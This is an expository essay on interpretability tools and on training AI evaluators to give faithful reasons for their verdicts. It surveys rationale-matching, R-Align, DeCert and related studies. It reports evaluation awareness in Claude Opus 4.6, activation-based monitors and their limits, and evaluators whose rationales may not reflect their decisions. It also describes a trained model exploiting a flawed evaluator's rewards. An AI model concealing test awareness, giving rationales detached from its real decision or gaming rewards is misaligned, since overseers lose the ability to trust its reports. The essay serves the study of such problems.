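Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for translating a language model's activations into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two copies are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original closely. Leaving out something important makes the match worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

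Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so. The researchers backed up their findings with independent methods, such as changing the prompt. The descriptions also included facts about users that a model could infer from context, such as their gender. A similar method might have shown that GPT-3.5 was attending to the nurses' genders.

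Such a description wouldn't have shown that gender determined the verdict. A model that reads "this author is educated" will presumably represent that fact somewhere, whether or not it affects the verdict. To find out, researchers would have to suppress that part of the activation and see whether the verdict changes, which is like swapping the labels in the text but done inside the model. The descriptions are also a kind of rationale, written by another copy of the model, and training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. They could still include invented details that don't worsen the match.

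Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool, a mathematical "lens" that shows which concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Their improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps a model uses in its reasoning, though they present it as an early result. The lens leaves less room for invention than a written description, but its output is harder to interpret. For example, if the word "old" appears among the concepts, it might refer to the label, the author or the plot.

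Anthropic already uses some of these methods. Lindsey explains that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the company's interpretability team has turned to work that can improve safety within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

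The research group Transluce hopes to combine experiments on a model with evidence from its internals. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training one model on many experiments on another, so that it can answer questions about the other model's behaviour. One such question is whether the studied model's written reasoning affects its answer or only rationalises an answer already reached. If the plan succeeds, a supervisor could ask the trained model why an evaluator preferred A, but she would still need to change A and rerun the evaluator to check the explanation.

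## What happens when an AI evaluator is trained on its reasons as well as its verdicts?

A supervisor who distrusts an evaluator's rationales can try to train it to write better ones. This training requires a score for each rationale, just as training on verdicts requires a label for each verdict, so someone has to decide what makes a rationale correct. Developers have tried two main standards. Under the first, a rationale is correct if it gives the reasons people gave for the same verdict. Under the second, it is correct if it is a valid argument for the verdict, whether or not anyone else has made that argument.

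Matching a person's reason for a verdict is different from giving a correct reason. Suppose a careers adviser prefers Reply A because it points out that an applicant's letter names the wrong company, while an evaluator prefers Reply A because it points out that the letter buries the applicant's main experience. The evaluator's reason is true and supports the verdict, but it doesn't match the adviser's. If the adviser had misread Reply A and praised it for spelling corrections it didn't make, an evaluator could match his reason exactly by saying something false.

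### Matching the reasons people give

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues develop the first idea using HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on each pair of answers into single reasons, such as "the first answer exceeds the length limit". The AI evaluator compares the same two answers and lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before giving its verdict. Another model then matches the evaluator's reasons to the human ones. Each of the evaluator's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad reason can't earn credit several times. A match scores 1 if it captures the whole human reason, 0 if it misses or contradicts it, and something in between if it captures part of it.

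An evaluator's *rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that it recovers:

rationale consistency = (S₁/H₁ + S₂/H₂ + … + S_N/H_N) ÷ N,

where N is the number of comparisons, H is the number of human reasons for a comparison, and S is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives.

In one example, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. The first answer offers four slogans with hashtags. The second offers three slogans for a product called Tips, and the annotators preferred it. They said that the first answer leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and breaks the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

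Two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o3-mini, also chose the second answer, so a test of verdicts alone would give both full marks. o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name and noted that the winner had dropped the phrase about playing in advance, which recovered three of the four points. o3-mini credited the second answer for stating that its slogans were under 100 characters, for its emojis and for labelling each option clearly, and recovered none of the four points.

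o3-mini's reasons are plainly worse, since an answer can announce that it keeps to a limit without doing so. But the annotators' reasons depend on how they read a garbled request. They took the limit to be 100 characters per slogan. If the user meant 100 words in total, the first answer keeps to it easily, with about 65. "Tips" may not be a product either. Perhaps the user wanted to advertise a piece of advice, to play your game in advance, in which case the second answer promotes an app that doesn't exist and the first is better. Comparing a rationale with the annotators' list can't settle which reading is right.

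Wang and colleagues tested 19 models this way. Even the best, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4. o3-mini agreed with people's verdicts about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower, so the measure can distinguish evaluators with similar agreement on verdicts. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching.

A score of 0.4 means that the evaluator left out much of what was on the human list, not that 60% of its reasons were wrong. That list pools the comments of several annotators, who each wrote little. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes the collection, reports that the average justification is 215 characters long because the instructions asked for one or two sentences. Justifications in an earlier collection without that limit averaged 483 characters. Any one of these annotators would probably recover only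 part of the pooled list. We would need to know how a careful person scores to judge whether 0.4 is poor.

The list can also contain mistakes. In one published example, about a program called futurize that updates old Python code, the human list includes the complaints that the first answer doesn't mention a certain option and that the second doesn't warn that this option has no official documentation. An evaluator that Wang and colleagues had trained wrote that the option doesn't exist. If that is correct, the first complaint was mistaken, since no answer should recommend a nonexistent option. The evaluator still got credit for matching three of the four human points, including the complaint about the first answer. Even an accurate comment may not be the reason the annotator who wrote it reached their verdict.

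### Rewarding the verdict, the reasons or both

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model by rewarding only correct verdicts, it agreed with people's choices more often, but its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that cited concrete evidence from the answers fell from about 94% to 45%, while the share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. This is probably because checking the evidence takes work, and the model gets the same reward for a verdict reached without it.

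Their remedy is to multiply two scores:

reward = reasons score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 or 0, as in verdict-only training. The reasons score depends on how many of the human reasons the evaluator lists and how early it lists them. Suppose people gave two reasons for preferring A, the wrong company name and the buried experience. An evaluator that lists those two first scores 1. An evaluator that lists "more concise" before those two scores (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or about 0.58, because one of its first two reasons matches and two of its first three do. If either evaluator then chooses B, its total score is 0.

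With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 and about 99% of the reasons cited concrete evidence. The model also gave better verdicts, averaging 84.6% on two standard tests of evaluators, compared with 80.3% when trained only on verdicts. Annotators' reasons therefore seem to contain information that is missing from the labels.

Rewarding the reasons alone failed because nothing encouraged the evaluator to reach a verdict that agreed with them. Its rationale contradicted its verdict in 7.8% of cases. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores, with 80% of the weight on the reasons, the rate rose to 16.5%. With the multiplied reward, it was 0.9%. The evaluator with the added reward averaged 85.5% on the standard tests, slightly better than the one with the multiplied reward, so a developer who looked only at verdicts would have chosen it despite its more frequent contradictions.

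Wang and colleagues then used their evaluator to train another model. On the creative-writing part of a public test, that model scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only evaluator. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Wang and colleagues attribute the creative-writing gain to constraints hidden in the requests, such as required elements and strict word limits. If they are right, the gain doesn't show that the evaluator learned what makes writing good, because the model may only have become better at following instructions. The evaluator's rationale consistency on creative writing also barely improved, from 0.24 to 0.25, although training on verdicts alone reduced it to 0.17.

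The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. In these experiments, o3-mini chose the better advertisements and gave poor reasons, but nothing suggests that it was hiding a goal.

### Reasons written to fit a known verdict

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of points with a yes-or-no test. An AI grader reads a reference rationale, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the evaluator's rationale identifies them. The paper uses the term *spurious correctness* for a right verdict whose rationale fails the test. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer comforts the user and offers a few suggestions.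 The other explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The evaluator prefers the first answer for its bulleted list, but the reason given in the reference rationale is the answer's empathy.

Two evaluators agreed with the HelpSteer3 labels about equally often (74.7% and 74.1%), but the first had poor reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40%. When Lai and colleagues used each to train another model, the first evaluator gave its model steadily higher rewards while that model's performance on other tests collapsed. The model trained by the second kept improving. Across all the evaluators they tried, the performance of the trained models correlated only weakly with the evaluator's accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.37), but very strongly with the share of comparisons in which both its verdict and its rationale were right (0.95). These correlations come from only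 a few evaluators, including the ones Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on the second measure, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The training method rewards the evaluator only when its verdict is right and its rationale passes the test. This reduced spurious correctness in a medium-sized evaluator from 40% to 29%, whereas training on verdicts alone increased it to 47%. Models trained using the first evaluator averaged 61.7 on a range of tests, compared with 59.4 for those trained using the verdict-only evaluator.

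The reference rationales are the weak point. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the comments of three annotators. The other collections had only labels, so Gemini received the winning answer and explained why it deserved to win. If it could find no important difference, it had to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. This procedure produces a reason for every label, including any wrong ones. The reason may be sound, but it doesn't record why anyone preferred the answer.

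Gemini 3 Pro also graded the evaluators' rationales in the final tests. It did best of all the models, with spurious correctness of only 2% to 6%, which is unsurprising since it had written the references. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly warns that a test is circular if the same family of models supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. People who checked 53 of Gemini's gradings mostly agreed with them, but they were checking whether the rationales matched the references, not whether the references were right.

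### A valid argument for the verdict

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method that does not use reference rationales. DeCert treats a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should establish the verdict, and scores it in three ways.

*Soundness* measures whether the claims are true and the inferences valid. A program splits the rationale into claims and checks each one against the two answers and against the claims it rests on. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim behind it, and the rationale's soundness on a criterion, such as correctness, is that of its weakest claim there. The scores combine as

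soundness = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ,

where each s is the soundness on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. If a claim has no support at all, the whole product is zero.

*Coverage* measures whether the rationale deals with what matters. Another model reads the two answers without seeing the rationale, lists up to six important issues and rates the importance of each. Then

coverage = sum of (importance × match × soundness of the matching claim) ÷ sum of importance.

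For the cover letter, the list might contain the wrong company name (importance 3), the buried experience (2) and the need for encouragement (1). A rationale that covers only the company name, with sound reasoning, gets 3/6, or 0.5. One consisting only of "more concise" gets 0.

*Decision support* measures whether the verdict follows from the comparisons that the rationale has established. For general questions, correctness has a weight of 0.30, following instructions 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. The calculation assumes the worst about anything the rationale leaves open:

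support = (1 + weights where the winner is better − weights where the loser is better − weights left open) ÷ 2.

Suppose a rationale shows that A is better on correctness and B on clarity, and doesn't mention the other two criteria. Support for A is (1 + 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.30. If the rationale also shows that A follows the instructions better, support rises to (1 + 0.60 − 0.15 − 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.60. Any score above 0.5 means that A would win under these weights even if B were better on every criterion the rationale doesn't mention.

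| What the rationale shows | Support for A |
|---|---|
| A better on correctness, B on clarity, nothing on the rest | 0.30 |
| The same, and A better on instructions | 0.60 |
| A better on correctness, nothing on the rest | 0.30 |
| A better on correctness, a tie on the rest | 0.65 |
| A better on correctness, B better on the rest | 0.30 |

The final score is the cube root of soundness × coverage × support, so a rationale that scores zero on any one measure scores zero overall.

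Sun and colleagues collected eight rationales, each with a verdict, for every comparison and trained an evaluator to prefer the better rationales to the worse ones. A rationale with the right verdict always ranks above one with the wrong verdict, however well argued the wrong one is. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best rationale with the worst if their scores differed enough. One such pair concerns two answers to the question of how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. The first answer is 6.62 hours, which is right, and the second is about five minutes. Both rationales conclude that the first answer is better, but one of them calls the five-minute figure factually correct and praises the first answer for using a standard simplification. That rationale scores 0.49, and the one that identifies the error scores 0.98.

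These pairs teach the evaluator something that labels can't, because the verdicts in each pair are the same. Adding them to verdict-only training for one small model raised the share of comparisons it judged correctly in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on one test and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. Training with DeCert used no human reasons, but it also brought the evaluator's reasons closer to people's. They rose from 0.21 to 0.26 on a matching score like the one Wang and colleagues used as a reward. So valid arguments and human reasons overlap to some extent, as we would expect if annotators often notice what matters.

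DeCert still depends on a judgment about what matters. It replaces the annotators' reasons with a model's list of issues and a table of weights, and each of these can be wrong too. When Sun and colleagues compared their chosen model's issues with those from human annotation on 500 examples, the model recovered only about 29% of the human issues. A rationale can therefore lose credit for discussing something important that the model missed.

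### Do the better reasons produce the verdict?

Matching and validity correspond roughly to the conditions of truth and support, and matching tests both indirectly. Neither tests the condition of operation. An evaluator could pick an answer because it is shorter, then write reasons that match the annotators' or form a valid argument, and still earn full marks under any of these schemes.

Sun and colleagues come closer by editing the evidence. In each of 1,000 pairs of answers, they made a small edit to one answer that changed an important issue, for instance by removing an error, and checked whether the rationale changed accordingly. One small model updated its assessment of the issue in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. The share of its rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. For a second model, the first figure rose from 87.2% to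 93.4% and the second fell from 30.5% to 7.3%.

This shows that the rationales respond to the answers and aren't just stock phrases, but not that the verdicts depend on the rationales. An evaluator may update its explanation when an edit removes an error and still choose answers by length. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

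Some indirect evidence suggests that training changed the decisions as well as the explanations. After DeCert training, the first model gave the same verdict in both orders in 74.2% of comparisons, up from 61.2%, even though the training included no swapped pairs. Position therefore seems to influence its verdicts less. But other irrelevant influences could still affect them, such as the date labels that swayed older evaluators without appearing in their rationales.

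*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a training scheme for evaluators that decide whether a text complies with a policy. The scheme runs the evaluator with and without written reasoning, and gives an extra reward when the reasoning turns a wrong verdict into a right one. It also penalises a wrong verdict more heavily if the evaluator gave reasoning for it than if it gave none. Reasoning that changes a verdict must have played some part in producing it, which is more than the other schemes establish. However, the extra reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning was true, and writing at length may help a model for reasons unrelated to the considerations it mentions.

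Reasoning seems to correct more verdicts than it makes wrong. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that small evaluators were about 10 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict. That is a good reason to let an evaluator reason, but it doesn't show that the reasons it gives reliably explain its verdicts.

### When one reason should settle the matter

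DeCert calculates decision support by adding up fixed weights, an approach holists reject. It can go wrong in the same way as the medical rubric that scored a dangerous dose above a safe one. If only answer A gives the safe dose, but answer B is clearer, more complete and closer to the requested format, the general weights give A a support of 0.30 and B 0.70.

If the labels are right, training on this score can't teach the evaluator to prefer the dangerous dose, because correct verdicts always rank first. But it does affect which arguments for the right verdict score highest. No criterion has a weight above 0.30 for general questions, so a rationale that rests on one decisive reason can't reach 0.5 unless it also shows that the responses tie on other criteria. The careers adviser who says only that A catches the wrong company name gets 0.30 if this counts as correctness. An evaluator could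 cite the same fact under instructions and completeness too, and get 0.85 without adding a new reason. The training may therefore teach evaluators to repeat one good reason under several headings.

The weights vary somewhat by kind of question. Correctness counts for 0.40 in code and science, and questions in other languages have an extra criterion for using the right language. This is generalism about kinds of question, much like Stephen Davies's principles for kinds of art, and it has the same difficulty with exceptions within a kind. A generalist could improve the formula by counting clarity only if the answer is safe. Berker's distinction suggests that the fault may lie in how the formula combines the criteria rather than in the criteria themselves.

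Training an evaluator on its reasons can't make up for a missing criterion. DeCert has no criterion for tone, so "A is less condescending" supports a verdict only if the evaluator can present it as a point about something else, such as following instructions.

### Tone, merit and contested stories

Wang and colleagues diagnose poor rationales by counting seven kinds of flaw, one of which, "Style Only", covers remarks about format, length or tone instead of content. Flagging such remarks is sensible when an evaluator praises emojis. But for the user who froze during a presentation, the two answers differ mostly in tone, and "the first is kinder" is a better reason than most remarks about content would be.

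The count of flaws doesn't enter the reward, so an evaluator can still earn credit for mentioning tone if the human list mentions it. But the list is less likely to include tone, because GPT-5 is instructed to drop subjective and vague remarks when it splits the comments, and to keep only specific problems. It would probably drop a comment that the last line of a poem is moving, since the comment is subjective and describes a merit. Lai and colleagues similarly require Gemini, when annotators disagree, to side with those who point out objective errors over those who cite tone or style, although the paper's opening example depends on empathy.

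Developers have good grounds for preferring reasons that are easy to check. A remark about style may hide a preference for the longer answer, and a false claim about a calculation is easier to catch than a false claim about warmth. But an evaluator trained on such reasons may learn to cite a small factual difference when one answer was better because of its tone. Its rationale would then look more objective but justify the verdict less well.

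The problem is most acute in creative writing. To test evaluators on it, Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 350 pairs, then removed those on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Agreement makes the test more reliable, but the 143 removed pairs are presumably those where it is hardest to say which reason is right. A high score on the rest would be weak evidence that an evaluator can handle a story that good readers disagree about.

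Even the agreed cases show how strongly people favor reasons they can check. Annotators were instructed to judge the quality and completeness of the writing, not its factual accuracy. Yet in one published example, a popular science article loses mainly because it mistakes Oz, a laser device, for a professor and names the wrong journal. This is a fair complaint about a science article, which should get its facts right, though it would be an odd one about a short story, where Professor Oz could be a fictional character.

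### One verdict, several justifications

Matching a single list makes most sense if each verdict has one correct justification. Studies of how people explain their judgments make this doubtful. Most of these studies use a text-inference task, in which people read a passage and say whether it supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that for 16 of 122 items, annotators chose the same label but explained it very differently. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes some of these items. In one, annotators agreed that the statement contradicted the passage, but only some assumed that the two were about the same event. In another, annotators agreed that the passage left the statement undecided, but disagreed about the statement's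 main point.

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted explanations by the kind of reasoning they used. Annotators who reasoned in the same way nearly always chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often reasoned differently. So an annotator's reasons predict their label better than the label predicts their reasons. Some of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that annotators differ in how often they use each label and in how they write explanations, and treats these differences as habits that a model can learn.

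One person can also keep a verdict and change the reason. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five annotators judge 170 statements twice, once against a text and once against a picture. Of the 850 pairs of explanations, 234 had the same label and a similar reason, and 157 had the same label but a different reason. New reasons were to be expected, though, because the evidence had changed. The pattern of disagreement on these 170 statements had also shifted between text and picture, so changed reasons may be less common for other statements.

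People's reasons differ even on these tasks, which have only three labels and fairly definite rules. None of the tasks involves judging which answer is better, but it would be surprising if people's reasons for preferring one story or piece of advice over another varied less.

Different reasons needn't conflict. Someone who prefers A for catching the wrong name and someone who prefers it for noticing the buried experience can accept each other's reasons. We could say that each person has given part of one full justification, which includes both facts and how much each matters. On this view, pooling annotators' comments is a good way to get closer to the full justification, and an evaluator that recovers part of it deserves partial credit.

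Other reasons do conflict. Two annotators might both prefer the second set of slogans, one because they think "Tips" is the product's name and the other because they think it means advice, which the second set makes sound more exciting. They can't both be right about what the user wanted, and asking the user would settle it. So at least one justification fails, even if the verdict is right.

Readers can also disagree in ways that asking the author or the user would not resolve. Suppose two people prefer the same story to its rival, but one considers its slow opening a merit and its abrupt ending a fault, while the other thinks the reverse. A realist about taste will say that at least one of them is wrong about the opening. A relativist can say that both justifications are correct, each by its own reader's taste. Pooling their comments would hide this question, because GPT-5 is instructed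 to ignore conflicting statements and would leave both the opening and the ending off the list.

Lai and colleagues concede that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same preference, but think this matters little in practice. The most capable models rarely fail their test, which suggests to them that the logic behind good preference data is fairly objective. This inference is plausible when one answer contains a plain error. The evidence is weaker for judgments about tone and stories, because Gemini wrote the references and models with similar training may explain their judgments in similar ways.

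*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences between people's preferences express different values and should not be removed as errors, and that forcing evaluators to name a single winner hides these differences. It recommends publishing each annotator's judgments separately. With separate lists of reasons, a developer could give an AI evaluator full credit for matching any one annotator well, instead of partial credit for matching a composite that nobody held. She would still have to check that the reasons are true, since an annotator can be wrong about what an answer contains. The evaluator could also earn credit for noticing the buried experience only if an annotator had noticed it, which is a reason to combine matching with a test of validity.
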